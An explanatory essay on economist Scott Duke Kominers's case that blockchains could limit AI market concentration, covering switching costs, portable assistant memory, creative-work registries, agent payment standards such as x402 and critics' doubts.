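# Scott Duke Kominers on decentralization as a check on concentrated AI power

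## The economic argument: how open networks could limit a dominant company

Scott Duke Kominers is an economist at Harvard Business School who studies market design, or how the rules of a market affect who trades with whom and on what terms. He is also a research partner at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He and his colleagues there argue that networks without a central owner could keep a few companies from controlling artificial intelligence (AI). Kominers and a co-author worked out the economics behind this argument in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, for online platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. Much of the later case about AI depends on that work.

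Kominers works in both academia and industry. According to his Project Syndicate author page, *Scott Duke Kominers*, he helps lead the Harvard Crypto, Fintech, and Web3 Lab and, with Steve Kaczynski, wrote *The Everything Token* (2024), a book on business uses of blockchain assets. His personal site, also titled *Scott Duke Kominers*, lists some of the companies he advises: Quora, koodos and OneChronos on marketplace and incentive design, and the crypto projects 1337 Skulls and Thingdoms.

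The networks he has in mind run on blockchains, which are shared records that many independent computers keep and no single party can alter. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies meet, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the messages, so everyone reads the same finished record and nobody can spend the same money twice. Valid messages also get onto the board eventually, even if some of the computers' operators want to keep them off.

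A token is a unit on this record that its holder controls and can transfer. A smart contract is a program stored on the record that runs automatically when its conditions are met. These guarantees take a lot of computing power because every validating computer repeats all the work, so large computations have to run elsewhere. Anyone can read the record unless its designers add further cryptography.

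Decentralization means that no single party can set or change the rules of such a network. Allen and colleagues also require that no small group of parties can control it, and they say that many crypto projects are decentralized in name only.

### The 2025 post and its authors

In June 2025 Kominers and six colleagues set out eleven possible uses of blockchains for AI in a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*. In the unsigned introduction, a16z crypto worries that people increasingly type questions into a prompt bar instead of visiting websites, and says it is unclear whether big companies or broad communities of users will control what comes next. The firm argues that blockchains offer "a counterbalance to many of the centralizing forces" in AI, but concedes that some of the uses seem years, if not decades, away.

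Each of the eleven items carries its own byline.

| Item | Author |
|---|---|
| Persistent data and context in AI interactions | Kominers |
| Universal identity for agents | Sam Broner |
| Proof of personhood | Jay Drain Jr. and Kominers |
| Decentralized physical infrastructure for AI | Guy Wuollet |
| Infrastructure and guardrails for interactions between agents | Kominers |
| Keeping AI-built apps in sync | Broner and Kominers |
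| Micropayments that support revenue sharing | Liz Harkavy |
| Registry for intellectual property and provenance | Kominers |
| Web crawlers that help compensate creators | Carra Wu |
| Privacy-preserving ads | Matt Gleason |
| AI companions that humans own and control | Wuollet |

The items that Kominers wrote or co-wrote concern what passes between AI systems and their users: a user's preferences and history, the standards by which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) deal with each other, records of who made what, and proof that an account belongs to a human. Wuollet wrote the two items on who supplies the hardware and who controls the AI itself. Wuollet also wrote the sentence that most directly addresses concentrated power: "Centralization of AI models among a handful of companies is a persistent concern".

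### Three costs

Kominers's own theory of how an open network restrains a dominant company is in an earlier paper on competition policy, *Can WEB3 Bring Back Competition to Digital Platforms?* (Catalini and Kominers, 2022). The paper begins with the observation that the internet opened several concentrated industries to competition, then produced dominant companies of its own in retail, media, music and communications. Catalini and Kominers attribute this to economies of scale and to network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it.

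Ownership makes these companies harder to compete with. A platform such as Facebook holds its users' posts and the record of their connections, and it sets the rules for outside developers. A dissatisfied user who leaves has to abandon those posts and connections. The time, money or data a user loses by moving is called the switching cost, and a high switching cost produces lock-in. Sellers face a related problem, since the company that writes the rules may also compete with them. Catalini and Kominers cite reports that Amazon copied its outside sellers' successful products. They also cite research on how Amazon steers shoppers towards its own goods, which found that the effect on consumers was unclear and possibly good in the short run.

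"Web3" is the industry's name for services that run on blockchains. Catalini and Kominers expect Web3 to lower three costs, and they use music as their running example.

The first is the cost of verification. Anyone can check on a public record that a digital asset exists, who holds it and where it came from, without asking a company to vouch for it. Holding a token can therefore be enough to prove the right to stream a song. An investor in a young musician does not have to trust a label to pay royalties, because anyone can inspect the code that pays them. The record could also support reputations by showing how often a person bought the tokens of artists who later became famous. People rely on big platforms partly because a known name makes strangers willing to deal with one another, and easier verification reduces that advantage.

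Blockchains can also make interoperability and portability easier. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to work together through shared standards. Applications on the same blockchain read and write the same record, so the first hundred users of a new service can immediately deal with the users of an established one. Portability is the ability to move one's data or assets between services. Someone who owns a piece of digital art as a token could display it in a virtual room, pledge it as collateral for a loan and offer it for sale on any marketplace, without those businesses needing agreements with one another. However, two games still need a further shared standard before a sword from one works as a sword in the other.

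The last is the cost of composability, or joining programs together. Developers can build on existing smart contracts without permission. On an ordinary social network, the company decides how people see posts. If the posts are on a public record, anyone can build a different way to view them, and readers can choose which to use. But Catalini and Kominers point out that a program that depends on other people's code can fail when that code fails.

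### Why the network effect moves

Portability affects competition the most. On a closed platform, the company captures most of the benefit of a growing network. Catalini and Kominers argue that on a blockchain, the benefit attaches to the token. A token gains value as more people want it or build things that use it, and its owner can take that value to a rival service.

They make the point in words, but a small inequality helps to separate its parts. Let Q be how good the incumbent's service is for a user, after paying for it, and q the same for a new entrant. Let B and b be the benefits the user gets from the other people that the incumbent and the entrant reach, and s the switching cost. The user moves to the entrant if

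q − Q > (B − b) + s

On a closed platform, B is far larger than b because nearly everyone already uses the incumbent, and s may be large too. A newcomer with a somewhat better product therefore fails to win users. On a shared record, both services reach the same people and assets, so B − b shrinks towards zero, and s falls because users can take their belongings with them. A newcomer can then win users with a slightly better product.

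The right-hand side also measures the incumbent's power. If the two services would otherwise be equally good, (B − b) + s is the most the incumbent can overcharge before its users leave. Catalini and Kominers describe the same restraint as a dual threat, in which new platforms can enter and existing users can exit. A company under both threats should have less room to exploit its position even after it has become large, a change enthusiasts describe as going from "don't be evil" to "can't be evil".

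The argument does not address Q. If an incumbent's product is much better, or much cheaper to provide at scale, an open record does not close the gap. Catalini and Kominers name two causes of concentration, network effects and economies of scale, and their mechanism works mainly on the first and hardly at all on the second. This limit matters for AI because people may stay with a service that has the best model available, even if they face no switching cost from its having learned their habits.

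### Two raids on incumbents

Catalini and Kominers give two examples from the crypto economy. One involves OpenSea, which was the largest marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique tokens that can represent things such as a digital artwork. Its rival LooksRare used the public transaction record to identify OpenSea's most active customers, then offered them its own tokens, loosely a share in the new platform, if they would list their NFTs there. A shop in an ordinary market could not do this because it cannot see its competitor's customer list. Making that list public, as a blockchain does, helps new entrants, though the customers may not welcome it.

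The other case involved Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. The SushiSwap team copied its code, changed it a little and opened a competing exchange. Uniswap lost some attention and liquidity, the pool of funds that lets people trade without moving the price much. An imitator can also copy the transaction history, which makes the copy compatible with the original from the start.

These are good examples of cheap entry but weaker evidence of lasting restraint on dominant companies. Catalini and Kominers wrote soon after the LooksRare campaign and credit it only with getting the new marketplace started. They don't document OpenSea or Uniswap cutting fees or offering better terms in response, which is the evidence needed to show that the threat disciplined either of them. LooksRare also paid people to join. A subsidy can attract customers without a better product, and they may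 leave once the payments stop.

### Users as owners

Kominers also made the case to the companies that would have to build such services. In May 2022 he and Jad Esber published an article in *Harvard Business Review*. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet, reproduces its summary. Users would own the posts and videos they make and the digital objects they buy, and could typically take them elsewhere. Esber and Kominers argue that companies have a reason to agree to this because it makes a new product easier to launch. A start-up can compete on the experience it offers without first collecting a large amount of data. It can also win trust more easily, because its key operations run on smart contracts that outsiders can audit and nobody can change unnoticed.

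New companies have a reason to build open networks, but a company that already has the data and users would give up an advantage by doing so. So the plan depends on newcomers growing large enough to force established companies to follow.

Catalini and Kominers also expect a token's owner, rather than a central intermediary, to profit directly when new applications make the token more valuable. How widely that spreads the gains depends on who holds the tokens and when they bought. In a study of crypto platforms for AI agents, researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a university consortium, looked at more than 1,900 projects. Token holders lost a total of $191.7 million, while the top 1% captured 81.4% of the gains, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site. These speculative tokens differ greatly from a user's portable posts or preferences, but they are an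 actual case of token ownership around AI.

### What the 2022 paper concedes

Catalini and Kominers call the outcome "far from predetermined", which is more cautious than the slogans about decentralization. Several of their reservations apply directly to the mechanism by which open networks could limit a dominant company.

Verification is easy only for information that is already digital. A token does not by itself give anyone rights outside the blockchain. New intermediaries will have to check, for example, that the person who registered a song wrote it and that the token corresponds to a copyright a court would recognise. Catalini and Kominers expect that without these intermediaries, web3 will lean towards fields that have little connection to the offline world, such as games, art and digital media.

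A company may also have less reason to spend heavily on building something if a rival can copy the code and the history and lure away the users. This ease of copying also restrains incumbents, and Catalini and Kominers do not try to determine which effect is larger. Decisions are slower, too, because changing the shared rules requires a vote of the token holders.

A company can still dominate an open network by running the service most people use to reach it. People who own cryptocurrency could hold it themselves, but most leave it with an exchange or a custodian because that is easier and feels safer. OpenSea became dominant on an open record through its brand and simple interface, then began to add proprietary features. Search costs may also keep some markets concentrated, since people go where they know they will find things. Consumers may not care enough about decentralization to accept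 a worse product, and Catalini and Kominers write that web3 services start at a "massive disadvantage" where convenience matters.

They compare this to email, whose protocols are open to all but whose users are concentrated in a few services such as Gmail. The example weakens the case for open networks less than it seems to, because someone with an address at a tiny provider can still write to every Gmail user. The open standard made it harder for a large email company to shut out the others, even though it did not keep email companies small.

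### Catalini's second thoughts

Christian Catalini, Kominers's co-author on the 2022 paper, had helped create Libra, the digital currency, later called Diem, that Facebook proposed in 2019. Kominers was an economic adviser to the project. In a later essay, *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini writes that Libra's "naive ideas for decentralization" failed once regulators got involved. Catalini thinks early crypto and the privacy advocates who took on the social networks went wrong in the same way, by having faith in openness without examining from first principles what they were up against, and admits, "I've made the same mistake".

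Catalini still expects open networks to win, but never by resembling the centralized product. Linux, the free operating system, failed on the desktop and succeeded only when cloud computing arrived. By analogy, decentralized AI will not beat the large laboratories by copying their service. Catalini looks for its strengths in expertise that people carry in their heads and no company has yet measured, in feedback that firms get from their own best staff and could decide to keep, and in open models that are slightly behind the leaders.

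This changes the 2022 argument more than the tone suggests. In that argument, an entrant could draw users away by offering much the same service on an open record, because users could leave easily. Now easy exit is not enough, and the entrant needs a different product. None of the strengths Catalini lists requires a blockchain, either. The worry about power has not changed. Catalini thinks that deciding who may use the most capable AI is too much power for any single company or government administration.

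### The critics, and who pays whom

The most thorough criticism comes from people who work on crypto themselves, in a survey by Allen and colleagues that IC3 released in June 2026. Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech edited it. Allen and colleagues address the general argument and do not cite Kominers.

The survey, like Kominers, treats decentralization as a remedy where one company or a few can dictate who uses a system and how it develops. But it finds that builders have mostly shown that decentralized AI is feasible, and have seldom measured whether it is cheaper or better than centralized AI. The University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026), which announces the survey's release, repeats this criticism and quotes Juels on the difficulty of joining software that has strict guarantees to models that nobody fully understands: "Combining the two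 naively can be like soldering Jell-O."

Both camps have a stake in the debate. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, and five of the seven contributors to the 2025 post are investment partners. They cite businesses and projects such as World, Story, Halliday, Catena and Coinbase. The firm discloses that some of its information comes from companies in its portfolio, but does not say which ones.

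The survey's funding comes from the same industry. IC3 invites companies to sponsor its research, and its industry and foundation partners supported this work. Several authors work at blockchain firms, including Ava Labs, Offchain Labs and Flashbots. Juels is Chief Scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose main business is oracles, which bring outside data onto blockchains. Sponsors from this industry would presumably have preferred a more favorable verdict, which makes the survey's doubts more credible. Its enthusiasm for oracles as a way to secure AI deserves the usual skepticism about conflicts of interest.

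The central dispute is whether a blockchain adds anything that a conventional open standard would not. Allen and colleagues repeatedly question whether it does, noting that AI agents can already make payments through centralized systems and that AI developers have experimented with public input on how models should behave without putting any of it on a blockchain. Catalini and Kominers themselves want regulation that supports interoperability, which could in principle do much to limit a dominant company without a blockchain.

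They argue that a public blockchain can commit to staying open. A company that opens its service to outside programs can close it again once those programs depend on it. On a public blockchain no single company has that choice, so developers and users can invest with less fear that the terms will change. The strength of this commitment depends on who can vote to change the rules. Allen and colleagues observe that votes are typically weighted by the number of tokens held, so a few large holders may be able to change the terms for everyone else.

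## Data ownership: portable AI memory and registries of creative work

Kominers applies the switching-cost argument to AI most directly in the opening item of the a16z crypto post. The item is about context, meaning what an AI system knows about a user and a task, such as the user's current projects, writing style and preferred programming languages. Kominers observed that in June 2025 users often had to explain all this again when they opened a new chat, let alone when they switched to another company's product. Once an assistant remembers this context, users lose more by leaving the longer they have used it.

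Kominers proposes turning the important parts of a user's context into a lasting digital asset on a blockchain. An assistant would load it at the start of a session, and the user could take it to any other assistant. He thinks games are a natural place to start, since a player's difficulty level and key bindings could carry over between games. He sees more value in coding and in work where the AI has to know what its user already understands. People could also license their expertise to others while keeping custody of the data behind it.

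### How a portable memory would work

Kominers describes the idea in a few paragraphs and omits most of the engineering. He mentions "key context elements" but does not specify their format or who would record them. An assistant gathers much of its context in conversation, so some company would have to copy that context into the user's asset after each session, and a blockchain does not compel it to do so.

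He is clearer that users would keep custody. In crypto, this normally means the user holds a private key, a secret number that authorizes any change to what they own. Nobody can reset a lost private key the way a company can reset a forgotten password. Many people would probably leave theirs with a custodian, as most owners of cryptocurrency already do.

Kominers does not discuss privacy in this item, but a public blockchain is a poor place for personal details because anyone can read them and nobody can erase them. A workable design would probably keep the context in an encrypted file elsewhere. The blockchain would hold only a pointer to the file, a list of the assistants allowed to open it, and a hash (a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file).

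Under that design, a rival assistant would ask for access. If the user approved, the user's software would send the assistant a key to decrypt the file. The assistant would check the file's fingerprint and load the text into the model's prompt. The company running the assistant would then have a copy. The user could withhold later versions but could not take back the one the company already had.

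Allen and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments as a partial fix for a similar problem in selling data. These are sealed areas of a processor where a program can use data that the machine's owner cannot see. Vana, a blockchain project, lets people pool data exported from services such as Reddit and Spotify and sell access to it, and it already processes the data in these environments. To handle personal context this way, the assistant itself would have to run inside one.

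### What a lower switching cost changes

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival assistant is worth $3 a month more to a user than the current one, but rebuilding context there would take $60 worth of the user's time. Over a year, the user would gain $36 and lose $60 by switching, so they don't switch. If portability cuts the cost of moving to $5, switching leaves them $31 ahead.

A lower switching cost limits what the incumbent can charge even if nobody leaves. If the two assistants were equally good, a $60 switching cost would let the incumbent charge up to $5 a month more than its rival over the year. With a $5 switching cost, it could charge only about 42 cents a month more.

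It also matters how long the user expects the rival's advantage to last. If AI companies overtake one another every few months, the user might count on only four months of it, worth $12. That would justify spending $5 but not $60.

Portability does not create the better rival, though. In AI, the extra $3 a month often comes from the underlying model, which is very expensive to train. Easier switching therefore increases competition among companies that already have strong models and helps small firms that build assistants on other companies' models, but it does not make a leading model cheaper to build. It could even add to concentration, since users who can move freely may all move to the best assistant.

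### Moving memory without a blockchain

Kominers calls blockchains "potentially the only solution" that is both forwards-compatible (able to work with systems that don't exist yet) and committed to interoperability. Few alternatives existed when he wrote. Six months later, Bendinelli (2025) still found in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* that most chatbots let users export their data but none let them import it, even though prompts and memories are essentially plain text.

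That changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, requesting a list of everything it has stored about them, word for word where possible. Users then paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* reports a test of the process and calls it surprisingly simple.

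Google added an import feature to its Gemini assistant in March (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users transfer memories by the same copy-and-paste method. They can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, in files of up to 5 GB, and continue old conversations. Google was still promoting the feature on 19 November in *ICYMI* (2026).

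Moving from Claude to ChatGPT takes more work. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a guide in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, explains how to export Claude conversations, ask Claude to condense them into one file, upload the file to ChatGPT and tell ChatGPT to save the useful facts one by one. ChatGPT's desktop app can import "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks. As of September 2026, full chat histories did not transfer directly between Claude and ChatGPT in either direction.

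These tools don't transfer everything. Anthropic describes memory import as experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep personal details. A user's context is also more than a list of facts. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In the illustration above, if an import recovers only half of the user's context, rebuilding the rest adds $30 to the $5, and the user is barely better off switching.

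Even so, the tools weaken the claim that portable memory requires a blockchain. A list of preferences in plain English is about as forwards-compatible as a format can be, because any language model can read it. Chris Dixon, Kominers's colleague at the firm, offers another counterexample in a16z crypto's *How web3 data portability reduces the power of centralized services*. If the company that hosts his personal website misbehaves, he can move the site to another host and keep his address and audience, all without a blockchain. Dixon argues that centralized services should be judged by whether they have high switching costs, and a text file can keep those costs low too.

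Kominers has a stronger case on whether companies will commit to keeping export easy. Anthropic and Google built import tools to attract other companies' users, as the title of Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* makes clear. A company has less reason to help its own users leave, and it could make export harder once it was far enough ahead of its competitors. Importing also gives users no more custody of their data than they had before, because it leaves two companies holding a copy. Google saves imported chats to the user's account and uses them to improve its services, which includes training its models.

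A blockchain would guarantee that the user's asset stays readable, but not that a dominant assistant keeps adding to it, and without those additions the asset goes out of date. The commitment to keep updating the asset matters most, and only the company that holds the context can make it. A law can require the company to do so.

### Portability as a legal right

The European Union has two such laws. Article 20 of the GDPR, its data protection regulation, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it on to another. It is unclear how far this right covers an assistant's inferences about a person. Bendinelli explains that companies have mostly complied by offering download tools that users operate by hand. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further and requires "continuous and real-time" portability, which in practice means direct connections between services.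 With such connections, someone could run two assistants side by side, both receiving the same information, and compare their quality.

The DMA's portability duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and consumers. In December 2025 it covered no AI assistant, although Bendinelli thought ChatGPT probably exceeded the user thresholds. In its 2026 *DMA Review*, the Commission decided against amending the law but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported that by June large technology companies were supplying figures on how many people used their assistants. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that law does not contain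 the DMA's portability duty.

The Commission has already used the DMA to require access to the systems that assistants run on. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android's features as Gemini by June 2027, and to share anonymized search data with competitors by the end of 2026, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). Portable memory is of little use if the phone maker's assistant gets better access to the phone than its rivals do, and no asset held by users would fix that.

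Unlike a blockchain, the DMA can compel a reluctant incumbent to comply, but legal rights have their own gaps. They apply only in the jurisdiction that grants them, and designating a company under the DMA takes years. The Commission counts only about 40 outside developers that have connected to designated companies' portability tools. As of April 2026, Google did not offer its Gemini import feature in the EU, Britain or Switzerland.

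### Registries for creative work

Kominers also proposes open, public registries for the creative work that AI companies train on and imitate. Creators would record what they own, and software could look up the terms and buy a license. He argues that copyright relies on costly intermediaries and on enforcement after the fact, while an AI system can take in a work at once and produce variations with a click. He accepts that people have reason to doubt that technology can protect intellectual property, since the internet has tended to weaken it. But he thinks creators could earn money from derivative works they now try to prevent.

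His main example of the infrastructure is Story Protocol, a blockchain built for registering and licensing intellectual property. He also mentions Emergence, a science-fiction franchise whose fans help invent its characters and world. A registry on Story records who created what.

Allen and colleagues describe how Story is meant to work. A creator registers a text, image or recording as an asset on the blockchain, and a smart contract sets the permitted uses, the royalty and how to credit the creator. The creator can choose a fixed fee or a share of revenue, and then receives royalties automatically when an AI model trains on the work or produces something derived from it. Their entry on Story covers its design and pricing but not how many works AI companies have licensed or how much creators have earned, figures that would show whether AI companies want such a registry.

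The automatic payment also depends on someone reporting the use. A smart contract cannot detect that a company copied a song from the open web and trained on it. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that a blockchain record of training data does not prove what went into a model. A registry like Story can make licensing cheaper for companies that want to pay, but creators still need courts to deal with those that don't.

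### A permanent record of a claim

Allen and colleagues discuss a more basic weakness of the registry when they address the belief that blockchains can tell human work from AI output. A blockchain can show that someone registered a particular file at a particular time and that nobody has changed the entry since, but not that the entry was true in the first place. If a detection program wrongly labels a photograph as AI-generated, the blockchain preserves the mistake permanently.

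Signing files at the moment of creation has limits. Some cameras attach a signed statement of where and when they took a picture, under an industry standard called C2PA. But someone can display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it with such a camera, and the new file will carry valid credentials as an authentic photograph. Someone could likewise retype a chatbot's essay in an editor that certifies human authorship. Genuine works can also lose their link to the registry if someone edits them until they no longer match it, and most tools for making and sharing content don't support this kind of record.

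Ownership raises the same difficulty, because a thief who registers a song before its composer does gets the earlier timestamp. Kominers is right that blockchains let people register work without an intermediary, but someone still has to check who created it, as he and Catalini conceded in 2022.

### Do data markets need decentralization?

Data is hard to sell even when its ownership is clear. Allen and colleagues explain that buyers cannot judge a dataset without seeing some of it, and that what they see already has value to them. A buyer can also resell the data, or mix parts of it with other data until the source is hard to recognize. Cryptography can help with the first problem. A seller could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove a fact about a dataset without handing it over.

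Allen and colleagues see an opening for decentralized markets because no company yet dominates the trade in AI data. Many sellers could compete under one set of public rules, and everyone would benefit from a single large market that no one owns. But when they looked at existing projects, they found it unclear what decentralization changes apart from how people pay. Some projects set prices centrally. Hivemapper's foundation, for example, sets the prices of the street images the project collects from drivers' dashcams. Others, including Story, let sellers set their own prices, and ordinary online marketplaces already use both approaches.

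Central pricing is not always worse for the people trading. Allen and colleagues cite a study of a vehicle rental marketplace that took over pricing from the owners. Renters paid less and owners' total revenue rose, though owners earned less per hour rented.

Registries could either reduce or increase concentration in AI. The largest AI companies can already negotiate licenses individually with publishers, and a registry with posted prices would let smaller developers license the same material without a legal department. But if paying for training data became the norm, the companies with the least money would find it hardest to afford.

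## Open infrastructure: shared standards for agents and proof of being human

Kominers expects AI agents to deal more and more with other agents, without a person directing each exchange. An agent preparing an advertising campaign might hire one agent to run statistics and another to draw the pictures. When he wrote about agents for a16z crypto's 2025 post, there was no general market for such exchanges. Agents mostly called on one another inside a single company's ecosystem, or through connections developers built case by case.

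He thinks blockchain protocols can supply the missing standards. Any agent could then connect to the same network, including kinds nobody has built yet. He doesn't explain the link to market power, but it is the network effect from his work with Catalini. A newcomer's agent, even a better one, is worth less if only a large company's agent can reach the sellers people want.

### Standards without a blockchain

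Agents already share some standards that don't use a blockchain. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and work together. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Neither company still governs its standard alone. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, according to the research site Heretic Research. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation the same year.

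These standards address much of what Kominers complained about. Two agents can exchange messages in an agreed format without a shared record, but they need one, or a company they both trust, when one has to pay the other or check its reputation. As Allen and colleagues point out, an Agent Card is only a claim by whoever published it. The case for a blockchain is therefore stronger for payments and reputation than for communication.

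### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent buys data on past delays from a small supplier for two cents. It pays through x402, a standard for making payments within web requests, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, divides such a purchase into finding the seller, authorizing the payment, carrying it out and keeping the accounts. Somebody could block or hinder the purchase at most of these stages.

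The agent has to find the supplier, and the supplier has to accept the agent as a customer. Coinbase also runs the main catalogue of x402 sellers, so it has some influence over which suppliers agents find. Broner's item in the 2025 post proposes a portable "passport" that would show the supplier whom the agent works for, how to pay it and how it has behaved elsewhere. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, already sets out public registries for such information. But the supplier can still turn the agent away, and a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, from April 2026, predicts that merchants will keep blocking agents until a common identity standard emerges. Allen and colleagues add that the need to establish a reputation often favors incumbents, so an open registry could protect them.

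Next, the user has to let the agent spend money. A smart contract can hold the funds and refuse any payments beyond, say, $5 a day, without a bank having to approve each one. If the user leaves the keys with a wallet company, that company can also refuse payments. The contract can enforce only the rules written into it, so an agent tricked by a malicious website could still waste the whole $5.

The agent requests the data, and the supplier's server answers with the web's long-neglected code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address. The agent signs an authorization and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, after which the server releases the data. The facilitator cannot redirect the money, but it can decline to submit the payment. The agent could then try another facilitator, although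 a single one dominates. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a July 2026 study of x402 by Ling, Zhou and colleagues, identified 30 facilitators on Base, the network where most of the money moves.

The currency is harder to avoid. Hodge (2026) found in *Who's Actually Paying?* that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin meant to be worth one dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze tokens and has done so to comply with sanctions. Coinbase controls Base, as the bitcoin news outlet TFTC points out in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). A supposedly permissionless USDC payment on Base therefore depends on at least two companies.

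Afterwards, the blockchain publicly records that one address paid another two cents, but not whether the delay data arrived or was accurate. A card customer could dispute the charge, but nobody can reverse a payment on the blockchain.

In this example, crypto most clearly benefits the supplier. A card processor takes on some of the risk of each merchant it signs up, and a16z crypto argues that processors will struggle to assess a merchant with no website or legal entity, only a server and a price list. With x402, any developer can start charging without a merchant agreement. Cards are also poorly suited to tiny payments. Zhang and colleagues explain that Mastercard's system for agents authorizes every payment separately, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of small purchases for one task.

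### Who governs the payment standard

Coinbase no longer runs x402 alone. In April 2026 it began forming a nonprofit foundation with Cloudflare and Stripe to govern the standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026). Another 20 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and American Express, joined as members. The Linux Foundation now looks after x402, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

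The best-known crypto standard for agents has the same kind of governance as MCP and A2A. The blockchain settles the payments, but a conventional nonprofit maintains the rules for requesting them. This may work well, since it keeps any one company from changing the rules alone. But it also gives large technology companies a say in those rules, and Kominers favors blockchains partly because they remove the need to trust such companies to keep a standard open.

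The industry also hasn't settled on one standard. Hodge lists three others: Google's AP2 for verifying that a user authorized a purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's ACP for buying within a chat, and MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, for payments between machines. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), MPP can settle in either stablecoins or ordinary money, so a business can adopt it without using crypto.

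### Software layers with many owners

Kominers and Broner propose a more ambitious shared standard for software that people build with AI. An engineer can now spend a weekend building a custom tool for viewing sales data that a large company might once have paid a consultancy millions to make. But two tools that do the same job may store and present their results differently, and either may break when the code it depends on changes.

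Broner and Kominers propose a "synchrony layer", shared software included in each custom program that would update continuously to keep the programs compatible. Developers and users would own the layer jointly through a blockchain protocol and earn rewards for improving it. Broner and Kominers argue that joint ownership would also deter sabotage, just as Microsoft has no interest in corrupting its .docx file format because doing so would hurt its own users and brand.

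The comparison with Microsoft leaves out how much of the loss each owner bears. Suppose a layer's tokens are worth $100 million and a malicious update would destroy a tenth of that. A sole owner would lose $10 million. Someone holding 1% would lose $100,000, and would still profit if the attack brought them $500,000. They might also sell their tokens first. The deterrent therefore weakens as ownership spreads, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on spreading ownership.

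The remaining owners would together lose $9.9 million, so they have good reason to check updates, though each would prefer that someone else do it. The protocol's rewards could pay reviewers. Continuous updating makes review harder, because harmful code could reach every program before anyone has looked at it.

AI may also reduce the need for such a layer. Allen and colleagues suggest that agents could read an unfamiliar service's documentation and write a connection to it on the spot. Broner and Kominers anticipate this argument, objecting that AI alone gives nobody an incentive to build and maintain these links. Their objection is good when links take a lot of work to maintain, but much weaker if an agent can make a new one in seconds.

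### How much agents are paying

There is better evidence on payments than on most of these proposals, because anyone can inspect the blockchain. In April 2026, a16z crypto estimated agent payments over x402 at about $1.6 million a month after filtering out wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate the numbers. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, based on data from x402's own website.

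Ling and colleagues later traced where the money came from and went in 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. Fictitious payments, in which a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, made up 54% of the value. That left at most $20.3 million, or about $2.2 million a month, of which they could trace only $187,861 to a service listed by name.

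The number of payments is even less informative than their value, because someone could reproduce all 136.7 million for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay.

Removing fake payments still doesn't show how many of the rest come from agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge, writing for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs in September 2026, tried to separate the two. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three networks since May 2025 and discarded about half as unlikely to be real commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million appeared to come from agents, depending on how strict the test was.

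Even the higher share comes to about $120,000 a month, far below a16z crypto's estimate. Hodge estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His tests may miss some real agents, because they count a wallet as a script if it always pays the same price.

Broader counts are also small. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites an estimate by the crypto firm Keyrock of $73 million in agent payments over a year, compared with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually. These studies show that the number of x402 payments is poor evidence that agents have adopted crypto. None of them measures how much agents spend by card, so they can't show whether agents spend more by card or in crypto.

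### Automation and autonomy

Allen and colleagues see some promise in having agents make small payments for web content. Such payments failed for decades because people found it tiresome to decide whether each article was worth a few cents. An agent can decide instantly under a policy its user has set. But they want the crypto industry to measure what its payment systems add over centralized ones, as they do for decentralized AI in general.

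They also argue that a crypto wallet does not make an agent autonomous, contrary to a common claim. Autonomy can mean that an agent acts on its own perception and learning, but a wallet does not make it more intelligent. It can also mean that nobody can tamper with a program or shut it down, but an agent with a wallet still runs on servers that its operator can switch off. The wallet does provide automation, because the agent can pay without a person approving each transaction, but conventional financial systems can offer that too.

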